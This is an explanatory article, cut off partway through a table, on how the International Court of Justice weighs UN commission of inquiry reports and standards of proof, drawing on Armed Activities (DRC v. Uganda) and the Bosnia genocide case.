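# The weight international courts give to UN commission of inquiry reports as evidence

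## Inquiry reports, international courts and standards of proof

A United Nations commission of inquiry is a temporary body that investigates alleged violations of international law and reports its findings. A state that sues another state before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that decides disputes between states, may submit such a report as evidence that a massacre took place or that a particular army carried it out. The judges then have to decide how much weight to give it, which is difficult because commissions and courts require different degrees of certainty. Most commissions report what they have "reasonable grounds to believe", but the ICJ requires much stronger proof before it holds a state responsible for something like genocide.

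In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority. The reports of a UN fact-finding mission were central to the argument over evidence. The ruling was the first of its kind against any state, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). The same mismatch between an inquiry's standard of proof and a court's could arise under an international agreement that limited the training of AI systems, if inspectors reported reasonable grounds to believe that a developer had crossed the limit and a tribunal with a stricter standard had to rule on it.

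### What a commission of inquiry is

Commissions of inquiry, fact-finding missions and commissions of experts are much the same kind of body, and all of them produce inquiry reports. The usual definition comes from *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), guidance that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) publishes for people who set up or staff these bodies. It defines them as temporary, non-judicial bodies that investigate alleged violations of human rights law, the law of armed conflict or international criminal law, and recommend what should happen next. In the two decades or so to 2015, OHCHR supported or fielded close to 50 of them.

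Several parts of the UN can create one. The Security Council set up the commissions on the former Yugoslavia (1992) and Darfur (2004); the Human Rights Council, a body of member states in Geneva, set up those on Libya and Syria (both 2011) and North Korea (2013). The General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights have all done it too. None of them needs the agreement of the state under investigation. This is the main break with the older practice of inquiry under the Hague Convention of 1899, in which two quarrelling states jointly asked a commission to clear up the facts between them. Devaney (2013), in *Killing Two Birds with One Stone*, counts this as an advantage of the UN model: a majority in a UN organ decides, so one party to the dispute cannot block the inquiry. (He adds that the states voting are only "notionally" disinterested.)

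Most commissions have three or five members, supported by a secretariat of investigators. They often have little time. The Human Rights Council created the 2011 commission on Côte d'Ivoire in March and asked for a report for its June session, which left about six weeks to investigate and write.

According to OHCHR, members of a commission of inquiry establish what happened, assess it against the applicable law, conclude whether violations occurred and, where relevant, who was behind them, and then make recommendations. In *Navigating between principle and pragmatism*, a study of UN inquiries into atrocities, Harwood (2018) observes that this work involves legal interpretation but that the findings "remain non-legal in fundamental ways". The report is not binding, and the organ that requested it may or may not act on it. It can be used to put events on record, to press governments, and to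 point prosecutors towards people and incidents that deserve a proper investigation.

Many commissions of inquiry have been instructed to identify perpetrators, but up to 2015 only two, on Timor-Leste and Guinea, printed names in their public reports. The others gave a sealed list to a senior UN official. The Darfur commission said it withheld names because suspects have a right to due process, witnesses need protection from reprisals, and it had no investigative or prosecutorial powers of its own.

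### What it cannot do

A UN commission of inquiry can only ask for testimony and documents, whereas a domestic prosecutor can usually get a court to summon a reluctant witness or order a ministry to open its files. When the Human Rights Council created the inquiry on North Korea, it could only "urge" the government to let the members in and give them information. OHCHR stresses that participation is voluntary and based on informed consent, even at the public hearings that a few inquiries have held.

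Governments under investigation often refuse to cooperate. They bar investigators from the country, withhold documents or intimidate potential witnesses. Investigators then work from outside, interviewing refugees across the border, flying witnesses to another country and studying official statements, as the inquiries on Gaza (2009) and Syria (2011) did. OHCHR notes that refusals have not stopped commissions from reaching conclusions. However, refusals do affect which conclusions they can reach. Harwood gives the example of the commission on Eritrea, which had no public financial data and so could not tell whether the government was meeting its economic and social obligations. Its findings dealt almost entirely with violations of civil and political rights, which refugees can describe from memory.

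No one cross-examines the witnesses in an inquiry, whereas in a contested trial lawyers for the other side question each witness and look for gaps, mistakes and motives. The investigators question witnesses themselves, generally in private, and OHCHR's rules classify every interview record as "strictly confidential". A commission may not share an account with anyone else, including courts, unless the source agrees. The accused state, and later the judges, may therefore read that "a witness" saw soldiers burn a village without ever learning who the witness was.

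Whatever standard of proof they choose, commissions are supposed to corroborate each account, which means finding support for it in a source that does not depend on the same information. OHCHR aims for two further independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, though one may be enough if the original source is strong. An investigator's own observation of a scar or a burned house can also count as corroboration. Sexual violence rarely has a second witness, so investigators may instead have to assess whether the account fits what they know of the place, the unit involved and the pattern of other attacks.

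### Why the argument is about weight

Lawyers distinguish the admissibility of evidence, which is whether a court will receive it at all, from its weight, which is how far it persuades the court once received. Common law countries such as England and the United States have strict rules on admissibility. Bills (2025), in *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, links this to their use of lay juries, whom the rules shield from material that might mislead them. Civil law countries, which leave fact-finding to professional judges, tend to admit all evidence and trust the judge to assess it.

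The ICJ is close to the civil law end of the spectrum. Its Statute, the treaty that governs how it works, contains few provisions on evidence. The drafters of 1945 carried most of them over from the Court's predecessor of the 1920s, and the conference record shows that they adopted them unanimously and "without discussion". Almost nothing in the Statute would let a state have an inquiry report excluded because it contains hearsay or anonymous testimony. The 2026 judgment's chapter on proof reflects this, with headings for the burden of proof, the standard of proof, the evidence relied on and "evidential weight", but none for admissibility.

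The Statute allows the judges to gather evidence themselves by demanding documents from the parties, calling witnesses, and commissioning an inquiry or an expert opinion. Bills finds them reluctant to use these powers. Devaney considered whether the Court might ask the Human Rights Council or the Secretary-General to set up a commission for a pending case, and concluded that this was unlikely to help much, because the Court hears few cases and could make such a request only during one. In practice, then, the judges mostly rely on evidence the parties submit.

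The burden of proof normally falls on the party that asserts a fact, and if the evidence falls short, that party loses the point. The Court said in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) that "the applicant must establish its case", words that Just Security's *Proving Genocide* and other commentary repeated during the Myanmar hearings. The Gambia therefore had to prove its allegations against Myanmar's army, although it is a West African state with no investigators in Myanmar and no access to its military files. An applicant in that position needs somebody else's fact-finding, which is a large part of why inquiry reports are used as evidence at the ICJ. Legal systems do sometimes shift the burden when one side can get the evidence far more easily than the other, but Bills describes this as an exception.

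### The standards, from lowest to highest

The standard of proof is how thoroughly the party bearing the burden of proof must prove a fact. The following table roughly outlines the standards that matter for inquiry reports, though the boundaries between neighbouring rows are less sharp than it suggests.

| Standard | Who uses it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Some UN inquiries | Reliable material, consistent with other verified circumstances, that tends to show the event happened |
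| Reasonable grounds to believe | Most recent UN inquiries | Enough reliable and consistent information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe the event happened |
| Balance of probabilities | A few UN inquiries; common law courts in civil cases | The event is more likely than not |
| Convincing evidence | The ICJ, for many allegations of unlawful conduct by a state | Evidence that persuades the judges, without a fixed formula |
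| Fully conclusive evidence | The ICJ, for charges of exceptional gravity such as genocide | The judges are "fully convinced" |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal courts | No doubt remains that has a reason behind it |

Commissions choose their own standard of proof, and OHCHR accepts that the choice may depend on how much information they can get. It asks only that they state the standard and explain it. Their wording can be ambiguous. The mission that investigated Israel's 2010 interception of an aid flotilla bound for Gaza decided matters on "the preponderance and quality of the evidence", which OHCHR classes as a balance of probabilities. But it did so to ensure that its members "felt sure of their conclusions", which is closer to the standard a jury applies in a criminal trial. A later judge therefore has to read a commission's explanation of its standard as well as the label.

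Neither the ICJ's Statute nor its Rules of Court mention a standard of proof, as Farnelli (2022) points out in *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*. He argues that national legal systems differ too much on the matter to supply a common principle, and concludes that the Court chooses the standard under a power inherent in its judicial function. The judges have written of "sufficient", "convincing", "conclusive" and "fully conclusive" evidence, seldom explaining how these differ. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in 2003 that the Court should make clear what standard it requires for what sort of fact.

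Scholars still disagree about how consistent the Court's practice is behind the terms it uses for standards of proof. Farnelli sees a fairly consistent practice, in which the standard depends on whether the other side has produced evidence and how grave the allegation is. Bills, after mapping the Court's cases, finds the practice inconsistent and poorly explained, although within limits. Both agree that graver allegations raise the standard, which is the aspect of the practice that matters most for inquiry reports.

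The rule that graver charges need stronger proof dates from the International Court of Justice's first contentious case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), which arose after mines damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The Court held that such an exceptionally grave charge required a degree of certainty that the evidence had not reached. In the Bosnia case (2007), it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of that kind, including genocide. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), an unofficial guide to the 2026 judgment, reports that the Court described itself as "fully convinced" about Myanmar's intent. The standard is lowest in disputes over where a boundary runs, where, according to Bills, the judges choose whichever version the evidence makes most plausible.

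A demanding standard of proof makes the Court less likely to condemn an innocent state but more likely to fail to condemn a guilty one. Bills attributes the Court's preference for stronger proof of graver accusations to its concern for sovereignty and reputation, and to its dependence on states' consent to hear a dispute. This preference disadvantages applicants, and the victims behind them, in the cases where the most people died.

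The courts attach no percentages to the standards in the table. Some commentators put the balance of probabilities at more than 50 per cent and proof beyond reasonable doubt at around 90 to 95, or as high as 98 in some accounts that Bills collects. Farnelli notes that "probability" here is a legal idea rather than a mathematical one, and refers to how strongly a judge believes something or how well the evidence justifies the belief. The order of the table's top two rows is also open to argument. Farnelli suggests that "fully conclusive evidence" may be only another name for proof beyond reasonable doubt, which would mean that the ICJ applies the same standard as a criminal court when the charge is genocide.

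### How both bodies can be right

Suppose a commission cannot enter a country, so it interviews refugees across the border. A woman says that soldiers shot some twenty people in her village. Investigators separately find two other villagers, in different camps, who give matching accounts, and a satellite image shows the village burned that week. This corroboration would lead a prudent person to believe her account, so the commission properly reports reasonable grounds to believe that the army carried out the killing.

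Years later the report reaches the ICJ in a genocide case. The government says that rebels in stolen uniforms did the killing. The image shows fire but not who lit it, the witnesses are anonymous, and nobody has asked them how they could tell a soldier from a rebel at dusk. The judges may well think the commission is probably right, but if they are less than fully convinced, they must decline to find that the army did it, and they will have made no mistake either. Their refusal means that the applicant did not prove the point on this material to the standard the charge required. It does not mean that the killing never happened or that the commission should have kept quiet.

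The gap arises partly because the institutions have different purposes. Aksenova and Bergsmo note that criminal trials deal strictly with whether an individual is guilty, whereas fact-finding missions pursue the aims set by their mandates. The Myanmar mission, which reported in 2018 on the basis of reasonable grounds (UN News, 2026), had a mandate to investigate and to help prevent further abuses, but not to adjudicate. *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026), an Opinio Juris commentary published six months before the judgment, concluded that the judges could not plausibly treat the mission's work as irrelevant, but also could not let its conclusions replace their own fact-finding. The judges must therefore decide how much weight each report deserves. The Court set out criteria for doing so in 2005, in a case about Uganda's war in the Congo.

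## How Armed Activities ranked sources by the way they were produced

The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sued Uganda in June 1999, while Ugandan troops were fighting on its territory. The DRC had earlier allowed Uganda to pursue rebels along the border. It withdrew that consent by 8 August 1998 at the latest, but the troops advanced hundreds of kilometres further into the country and stayed until June 2003. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the ICJ (2005) held that Uganda had used force illegally, had occupied Ituri district, and was responsible for killings, torture and looting by its soldiers.

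The two governments had submitted a large number of documents, including Security Council resolutions, reports by UN special rapporteurs (independent experts appointed to follow a country or a theme) and the Secretary-General's reports on MONUC, the UN peacekeeping mission in the Congo. They also submitted white papers, NGO reports, books and newspaper cuttings. The judges undertook to decide which items had probative value, meaning the capacity to prove a disputed fact, and to explain what they left out. They set out their criteria in a single paragraph, drawing on the court's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Almost all of that paragraph concerns who produced the evidence, when, for what purpose and whether anybody had tested it, and it does not make UN origin a criterion.

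### Material prepared for the case or from a single source

The ICJ treats evidence prepared specially for a case "with caution". It applied this rule to evidence the DRC offered to show that Ugandan soldiers had joined a raid on Kitona, an airbase near the Atlantic some 1,800 kilometres from Uganda. According to the DRC, Ugandans and Rwandans boarded airliners at Goma, in the east, on 4 August 1998 and flew to Kitona to march on the capital. Its evidence included an interview with an airline pilot who remembered both Rwandans and Ugandans at a hotel. The interviewer was a legal adviser at the Congolese "Service for the Military Detection of Unpatriotic Activities", and he spoke to the pilot more than three years after the raid, when the case was already before the Court. The judges thought this setting was not conducive to impartiality, though they did not find that anyone had pressured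 the pilot. They added that his account could not have proved a Ugandan landing at Kitona anyway.

The Court treated Uganda's own affidavits with the same caution. In November 2002, the Ugandan army's chief of staff swore that the DRC held no Ugandan prisoners of war and that the officer the DRC had named as a prisoner did not exist. Uganda had obtained this affidavit for the case. The Court reasoned, without questioning the man's honour, that a senior officer of a state at war, and now in litigation about that war, tends to identify with his country's interests.

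The same caution applies to material "emanating from a single source", because one story can look like several when others repeat it. Some of the newspaper and magazine articles about Kitona were based on one Agence France-Presse report of 2 September 1998, and others came from an interested source or named no source. They also disagreed, with one author describing 150 Ugandans under a Rwandan colonel and another a Ugandan battalion several hundred strong. The Court was prepared to use press reports as evidence if they were consistent on the main facts, but these reports were not.

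### Evidence from the time and admissions by the accused side

The Court prefers "contemporaneous evidence from persons with direct knowledge". In the Kitona episode, this preference hurt the DRC's claim that Uganda had taken part, because the DRC's own statements from 1998 attributed the operation to Rwanda. On 13 August 1998 the DRC's ambassador to the UN told the press that Rwandan soldiers had carried out the operation. On 2 September he wrote to the Security Council about 800 soldiers from Rwanda. A government white paper put the number at 600 to 800, all Rwandan. A UN special rapporteur's report of February 1999 also referred to Rwandan troops. The Court concluded that the DRC had not established Ugandan participation.

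Even a statement made soon after the event needed evidence of how it was obtained. Another pilot, whose plane the raiders had allegedly hijacked, gave a statement in October 1998, ten weeks after the event. He said that Ugandan officers at the hotel had told him of a plan to topple President Kabila within ten days. The judges found this "of some particular interest", but the file did not show how or in what circumstances he had come to give the statement. Anonymous testimony in an inquiry report can leave judges without similar information.

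The Court also gives "particular attention" to reliable evidence in which officials acknowledge facts that harm their own state. The reasoning is that people seldom invent facts against their own side. General Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in the DRC, had testified in Uganda about "the capture of Beni, that was on 7 August 1998". On the strength of such statements the judges were satisfied that Uganda had taken Beni that day. They also gave weight to a Ugandan lieutenant colonel's account of the march on the town of Watsa, although he wrote it almost three years later, because it was detailed, specific and against Uganda's interest. (The sources gave 24, 25 and 29 August for the capture of Watsa. The Court left the exact date open and treated the capture as proven.)

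Uganda told the Court that it had acted in self-defence from mid-September 1998, in an operation called Safe Haven. But Kazini had testified that Safe Haven began with the capture of Beni in August, so the judges treated the August fighting and the later advance as one campaign. They rejected the self-defence claim because the operation's stated aims were not consistent with self-defence and because Uganda had not shown that the DRC was behind the rebel attacks it complained of.

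Uganda's evidence on those attacks was much weaker than Kazini's testimony. The Court accepted that five rebel attacks had taken place, including one on a technical school in which the attackers killed 33 students and abducted 106. But to link the attacks to the DRC, Uganda relied largely on internal documents, some of them unsigned, unauthenticated or illegible. An undated, unsigned military intelligence report was its only source for the claims that Sudan, then an ally of the DRC, had bombed Ugandan positions and sent a brigade to the front. The judges found nothing in this material that they could safely rely on.

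### The Porter Commission and testimony tested by cross-examination

Kazini had testified to an inquiry that Uganda itself had set up. In 2001, when UN experts and others were accusing Ugandan officers of plundering the Congo, the government appointed a judicial commission under Justice Porter, a retired British judge, to investigate. Soldiers and ministers gave evidence to it under oath.

The ICJ ruled that testimony from people directly involved in the events "merits special attention" when judges experienced with large and technical bodies of fact have then cross-examined them. The Court also trusted the Porter Commission's report because nobody had challenged its credibility since publication and both states accepted it, although Uganda argued that it did not support the DRC's allegations. The absence of challenge is also a separate criterion, since the Court gives weight to evidence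 whose correctness impartial people have not disputed, even before the litigation began.

The description of a specially valuable source fits the Porter Commission so closely that the judges may have written it with the commission in mind. Applied to inquiries in general, it sets a standard that very few reports can meet, because witnesses in UN inquiries are not cross-examined. Judged on cross-examination alone, an inquiry created by the accused state therefore ranks above an independent one created by the UN.

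The Porter Commission findings on which the Court relied were damaging to Uganda, so they met two of the criteria, since judges had tested the testimony and it amounted to admissions by Uganda's own officers. Findings in Uganda's favour met only the first. The commission reported, for instance, that the government had no policy of exploiting Congolese resources. The Court reached the same conclusion, but on the ground that it lacked credible evidence of such a policy, meaning that the DRC had not proved its claim. The Court therefore did not need to treat a government's inquiry as proof that the government was innocent.

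### UN reports on killings in the Congo

Few of the worst allegations in the case had been through anything like a trial. To prove massacres, torture and the burning of villages, the DRC relied mainly on UN reports and on testimony that NGOs had collected. The Court said that it would consider evidence in UN documents "to the extent that they are of probative value" and are supported by other credible sources where necessary, but it did not say when such support is necessary.

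The Court then went through the documents. A special rapporteur had reported massacres by Ugandan troops in Beni on 14 November 1999 and, in a second report in February 2001, described further killings and torture. The Secretary-General had concluded in June 2000 that the Rwandan and Ugandan armies should answer for the deaths and damage in Kisangani, and the Security Council had deplored the loss of civilian lives there. MONUC's 2004 special report on Ituri contained much evidence that Ugandan soldiers had directly taken part in killing civilians and destroying their houses. It attributed the destruction of hundreds of localities to the soldiers and an allied militia.

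The ICJ found this "coincidence of reports from credible sources" convincing evidence that Ugandan forces had committed massive human rights violations and grave breaches of the law of armed conflict. None of these reports had the qualities of the Porter Commission's work, but several UN bodies had described the same conduct by the same army over several years, and the judges thought so much agreement unlikely unless the accounts were broadly true.

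Further findings followed the same pattern. After the fighting in Kisangani, an inter-agency UN mission reported that six days of indiscriminate shelling had killed more than 760 civilians, wounded about 1,700 people and driven 65,000 from their homes. The Court used that report to find that Ugandan troops had failed to distinguish between civilians and soldiers. It relied on special rapporteurs, the Secretary-General and MONUC to find that Ugandan officers had stirred up the conflict between the Hema and Lendu peoples in Ituri. This time it also cited a source outside the UN, a 2003 Human Rights Watch report, as corroboration. On the training of child soldiers, it cited only three UN reports and called the evidence "convincing".

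The Court did not accept the DRC's claim that Uganda had a deliberate policy of terror. The DRC said the near-total impunity of the soldiers confirmed the policy, but the Court had no specific evidence of one. UN reports had persuaded the Court of what the soldiers did, but it needed separate evidence to conclude what the government intended.

Uganda objected to MONUC's report on Ituri on grounds that respondents still use. It argued that peacekeepers had no mandate for investigations "of a specifically legal character" and had serious trouble reaching Ituri. The judges recorded the objection but did not answer it in their findings. They relied on the report without discussing how MONUC's staff had gathered their information.

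### The UN expert panels and the looting claim

The Court had both types of source for the claim about natural resources. Besides the Porter Commission's report, the DRC submitted reports from the UN panels of experts on the illegal exploitation of the country's natural resources and other wealth. These panels resembled commissions of inquiry, and no court had tested their conclusions.

The judges held that the Porter report and the panel reports gave them "sufficient and convincing evidence" to decide the claim, but they accepted the reports only "to the extent that they have later proved to be probative". This wording is obscure and leaves open whether a panel's finding could have been sufficient proof without support from Uganda's own inquiry.

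The Court seems to have treated the UN panels' reports as support for a case based on the Porter Commission's report, though it never said so. Its detailed account of the looting comes from the Porter report. Kazini had sent radio messages ordering his officers to stop doing business in the Congo, but the Commission concluded that he wrote them "to cover himself, rather than to prompt action". It found that he had actively supported Victoria, a company that smuggled diamonds through Uganda, and had told his commanders to let it trade undisturbed. It also had no doubt that Ugandan soldiers were levying a tax on gold. The Court cited such passages by paragraph number, but cited no particular finding of the UN panels. Seventeen years later, it described its earlier position more plainly, writing that the Porter report and some of the UN reports had probative value "when corroborated by other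 reliable sources".

### What the Court refused to rely on

The DRC also claimed that Uganda had created and controlled the Congo Liberation Movement (MLC), a rebel group under Jean-Pierre Bemba. If so, Uganda would be responsible for the rebels' actions as well as those of its own soldiers. The ICJ set aside a series of items of evidence on this point because they lacked corroboration, relied on second-hand reports or did not support what the DRC claimed. It also found some of them partisan.

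The judges declined to rely on passages from the UN Secretary-General's report on MONUC of 4 September 2000, noting that the report acknowledged relying on second-hand accounts. They also set aside reports by Human Rights Watch and the International Crisis Group (a research organisation that studies armed conflicts), articles from a news bulletin and a magazine, and the statement of a deserter who was helping a Congolese military commission prepare material for the case.

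The same organisations had supplied evidence that the Court accepted on other points:

| Source | Where the Court relied on it | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's reports on MONUC | Deaths and damage in Kisangani; child soldiers; Ugandan control of the town of Bunia | Passages of the September 2000 report on the MLC |
| Human Rights Watch | Ethnic violence in Ituri (report of July 2003) | The MLC (report of March 2001) |
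| International Crisis Group | Ugandan training of MLC fighters (report of 20 August 1999) | The MLC (report of 17 November) |

So the Court ranked individual passages, and a passage's rank did not depend only on who had written the report. The differences between passages are clearest in the Secretary-General's reports. One of them stated that the Ugandan army was in effective control of Bunia. That information came from MONUC's military observers in the town, and the Court used it together with a letter in which Kazini appointed a governor for the new province. The passages on the MLC were not based on comparable observers' accounts. The Crisis Group's report of August 1999 was useful because it recorded what Bemba had said at the time about Ugandan instructors, and his later book agreed with it.

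The Court found no credible evidence that Uganda had created the MLC and no probative evidence that Uganda controlled it. Uganda admitted that it had trained and armed the group, and that admission was enough for the Court to find separately that it had unlawfully intervened in a civil war. Because the Court did not find that Uganda controlled the MLC, Uganda did not later have to pay for damage that the rebels had done outside Ituri.

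### Did the Court delegate its fact-finding?

Critics have accused the Court of a "total delegation" of fact-finding. Halink (2007), in *All Things Considered*, argued that it had delegated its assessment of the facts to the United Nations. The findings on human rights give this criticism considerable support. The judges listed what UN bodies had reported, observed that the reports agreed, and adopted their conclusion. They did not examine how investigators had chosen their witnesses, what they had discarded, or what standard of proof they had applied.

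The judges also did not check whether the agreeing reports were independent. The Secretary-General's reports on MONUC and MONUC's own special report came from the same mission and probably drew on some of the same staff and informants. The Security Council adopted its resolution on Kisangani on 16 June 2000, four days after the date of the Secretary-General's report on the fighting there. The Council may well have been reacting to that report, in which case the resolution shows that governments believed the Secretary-General but adds little evidence that he was right. A judge who wanted to rely on a "coincidence of reports" should have asked how many separate sources of information the reports were based on.

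The word "total" is harder to defend, because the Court did not simply leave the facts to the UN. It rejected passages from a UN report on the MLC and explained why. It refused to infer a policy of terror from the many atrocities in the UN record. It assessed the military campaign town by town, using Ugandan testimony, lists of capture dates and both sides' admissions, and found no convincing evidence that Ugandan forces had taken several of the places the DRC named. It relied mainly on the Porter Commission for its findings on looting.

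The human rights findings themselves can also be defended. The DRC had to prove only that Uganda's army had committed the kinds of violations alleged, and the Court said expressly that it did not have to make findings on each incident. Mistakes in individual accounts matter less to such a general claim, provided that they don't all come from the same mistaken source. Uganda also had years to show that the reports were wrong. It contested both the alleged incidents and the reports behind them, but the Court found the UN evidence more convincing.

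The criticism of the Court's method seems right, but it seems to overstate how far the problem extended. The judges probably reached the correct general conclusion about the Ugandan army, but on killings and torture they did not make clear why they trusted the reports as much as they did. They also made no findings on individual incidents. The lack of such findings did little harm in 2005, when the Court was deciding whether Uganda was responsible, but it became a serious difficulty when the Court had to decide how much Uganda owed.

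### Putting a figure on the damage in 2022

The 2005 judgment left the two states to negotiate compensation. They met on and off for years, including four times at ministerial level, and gave up in March 2015. The DRC then returned to the Court, which held hearings in April 2021. The ICJ's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022) set the amount almost two decades after the last Ugandan troops left.

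Uganda argued that the DRC had to prove precisely which people and property had suffered harm, where and when, and that specific Ugandan actions had caused it. It could cite the Court's 2005 judgment, which referred to the DRC's opportunity to prove the "exact injury". It also pointed out that claimants had managed to gather evidence after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and after the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. The DRC replied that the continuing conflict had destroyed evidence, that it lacked resources, and that many victims were traumatised and had little education.

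The Court rejected Uganda's demand for precision. It said that in a case of mass injury, judges can estimate the extent of the damage without the name of every victim or details of every building. It held that responsibility requires a higher standard of proof than the amount due, and that the compensation stage "calls for some flexibility". The precedent it found most useful was the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which had dealt with damage from the war between those two countries, and the Court adopted its approach. That commission had required clear and convincing evidence that damage had occurred but accepted less rigorous proof of its size, and it had lowered its awards to allow for the uncertainty.

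The burden of proof also differed by region. Uganda had been the occupying power in Ituri, with a duty to protect people there even from rebels it did not control. The Court therefore presumed Uganda liable for harm in Ituri unless Uganda showed that its failures as occupier had not caused the injury. Elsewhere the DRC bore the usual burden of proof. The DRC had proposed that Uganda pay for 45 per cent of all the damage in the war, arguing that this was the share of Congolese territory under Ugandan influence, but the Court found no basis for that in law or in fact.

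### The Mapping Report and the Court's own experts

Most of the DRC's own evidence was too weak to support a precise calculation. The ICJ said it therefore had to take account of other material, especially investigative reports from UN bodies. The court already had many of these reports in 2005, when it made no findings on individual incidents. But the reports described a considerable number of incidents, and the court now used those descriptions to estimate the damage.

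Another important source was the Mapping Report, which OHCHR published in 2010. It documents the most serious violations in the DRC between March 1993 and June 2003 by all sides, not only Uganda. Its standard of proof was "reasonable suspicion", one step below reasonable grounds to believe. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment*, a commentary from the US military academy at West Point, contrasts the Court's generally low opinion of the DRC's evidence with the relatively high probative value it gave to the Porter and Mapping Reports.

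The Court also used its power to appoint experts, over Uganda's objection that this relieved the DRC of its duty to prove its claim. In October 2020 it chose an epidemiologist, a specialist in conflict minerals, an accountant and the director of a peace research institute. Uganda objected to three of the four. The experts had about ten weeks to estimate the number of civilian deaths, the quantity and value of the resources taken, and the property damage. Lawyers for both sides later questioned them about their work at public hearings, a test the Mapping Report had not undergone at the Court.

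However, the experts were only partly an independent check on the UN reports. The Court instructed them to work from the case file and public documents, "particularly the United Nations Reports mentioned in the 2005 Judgment". Where an expert's estimate agreed with those reports, the agreement might have come from shared sources.

The results varied by type of damage. On deaths, the judges concluded that neither the DRC's material, nor the experts' reports, nor the UN reports could establish even an approximate number for which Uganda owed compensation. They nevertheless said that the evidence suggested a range of 10,000 to 15,000. These statements are hard to reconcile, but the most charitable reading is that the range was an order-of-magnitude estimate, good enough to guide an overall award but not to multiply by a fixed sum per death. For people displaced by the fighting, the range was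 wider still, from 100,000 to 500,000 in Ituri alone. The Court could not give even a broad estimate of the number of rape victims, though it found that sexual violence had been widespread.

The expert's report added nothing relevant on property. The Court found a "convincing record" of large-scale pillaging in Ituri in the Mapping Report and other UN reports, but could not use them to calculate the value of what people had lost. The experts were most useful on natural resources. The Court called the expert's method for gold, diamonds and coltan (an ore used in electronics) convincing overall, and included all three in its award. The calculations for timber were rougher, and the Court allowed less than the expert had estimated.

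### From a range of deaths to a lump sum

Since it could not calculate individual losses, the Court awarded what it called a global sum for each broad category of damage. It may do this exceptionally, when the evidence leaves no doubt that an unlawful act caused real injury but does not allow a precise measurement. The sum has to lie within the range of possibilities that the evidence indicates, and the judges may also take fairness into account. The DRC's final claims and the awards compare as follows:

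| Type of damage | Final claim (US$) | Award (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to persons | 4,350,421,800 | 225,000,000 |
| Damage to property | 239,971,970 | 40,000,000 |
| Natural resources | 1,043,563,809 | 60,000,000 |
| Damage to the wider economy | 5,714,000,775 | 0 |
| Total | 11,347,958,354 | 325,000,000 |

The Court refused the DRC's further request for $125 million for non-material harm and a reconciliation fund. The award came to about 2.9 per cent of the final claim in the table. The case note *The International Court of Justice's 2022 reparations judgment in DRC v. Uganda* compares the award with the DRC's original demand of $13,478,122,950, of which it was an even smaller share. According to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, Uganda was to pay five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026.

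Weak evidence explains only part of the shortfall. Half of the final claim was for damage to the Congolese economy as a whole, and the Court found neither a sufficiently direct link to Uganda's conduct nor a basis for even a rough estimate. The Court was also stricter where the DRC should have had its own records. It dismissed claims for losses to the army and the national electricity company because the government could have obtained evidence of them, whereas a displaced family in Ituri usually could not obtain evidence of its losses.

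The $225 million global sum for damage to persons was far from ordinary compensation. It covered deaths, injuries, rape, the use of child soldiers and displacement, and the Court gave no separate figure for deaths. Using the Court's range for the number of deaths, the whole sum would come to between $15,000 and $22,500 per death, so the implied amount for each death is lower than that.

The Mapping Report could be useful in these proceedings despite its low standard of proof because the 2005 judgment had already settled the hardest issue, Uganda's responsibility, and neither side could reopen it. In Ituri, a report that reliably described a massacre but could not identify the killers might still help the DRC, since Uganda had to explain why it was not liable. The discount protected Uganda against some of the remaining uncertainty. An applicant that offers a similar report to prove that a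 state committed the violations has none of these advantages.

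## Judging independence and care in the Bosnia and Croatia genocide cases

Bosnia and Herzegovina sued Yugoslavia, the state later known as Serbia, for genocide in 1993. At the time, Bosnian Serb forces were killing Muslims and driving them out of much of Bosnia, with money and weapons from Belgrade. The Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, committed with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. Bosnia had to prove the acts, the intent and Serbia's responsibility, all to the Court's highest standard.

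In the Bosnia and Croatia cases, the judges could weigh UN reports against criminal judgments, which they could not do in the Congo case. The Security Council had set up the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to prosecute people for crimes in the same wars, and by 2007 the tribunal had been holding trials for over ten years. Its judgments covered many of the places described in the UN reports on Bosnia.

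### Source, process and quality

The International Court of Justice (2007) repeated its 2005 criteria and added a shorter test for reports from official or independent bodies. Their value depends, among other things, on their source (partisan or neutral), the process that produced them, and their quality or character. The Court illustrated differences in process by contrasting an anonymous press report with the product of "a careful court or court-like process". Its examples of quality or character were statements against interest and facts that the parties accept.

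Under the test, independence and method are separate considerations. A neutral body can still work carelessly, and a partisan one can accurately record a damaging admission. The Court did not rank the three considerations or say whether strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

The Court discounted some of Bosnia's evidence on sexual violence against men because of how it was produced. Bosnia cited an article in *Le Monde* about a study by the World Health Organization and the European Union. The article also gave an NGO president's figure of about 5,000 male victims. The Court observed that the article was a secondary source, that the study's results were preliminary, and that nothing showed how the NGO had arrived at its figure.

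The judges were much more receptive to András Riedlmayer's survey of destroyed mosques and churches. He had documented 392 sites, inspecting 60 per cent of them himself and using photographs and other corroborated information for the rest. None of the 277 mosques in the survey had escaped damage. Serbia's lawyers cross-examined him on his method and pointed out that the municipalities he surveyed covered only a quarter of Bosnia, but the judges found his work persuasive for that area. A critic could have called the survey partisan because he had compiled it for the ICTY prosecutor, but he could explain and defend his method before them.

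### Why trial findings counted for more than charges

The parties relied on documents from every stage of the ICTY's work. The Court went through the stages and gave them very different weight:

| Step at the ICTY | What it involved | Weight at the ICJ |
|---|---|---|
| Indictment | Allegations by the prosecutor | None, as a general rule |
| Confirmation of the indictment | One judge finds enough evidence for a case to answer | None |
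| International arrest warrant | Three judges find reasonable grounds to believe that the accused committed a crime charged | None |
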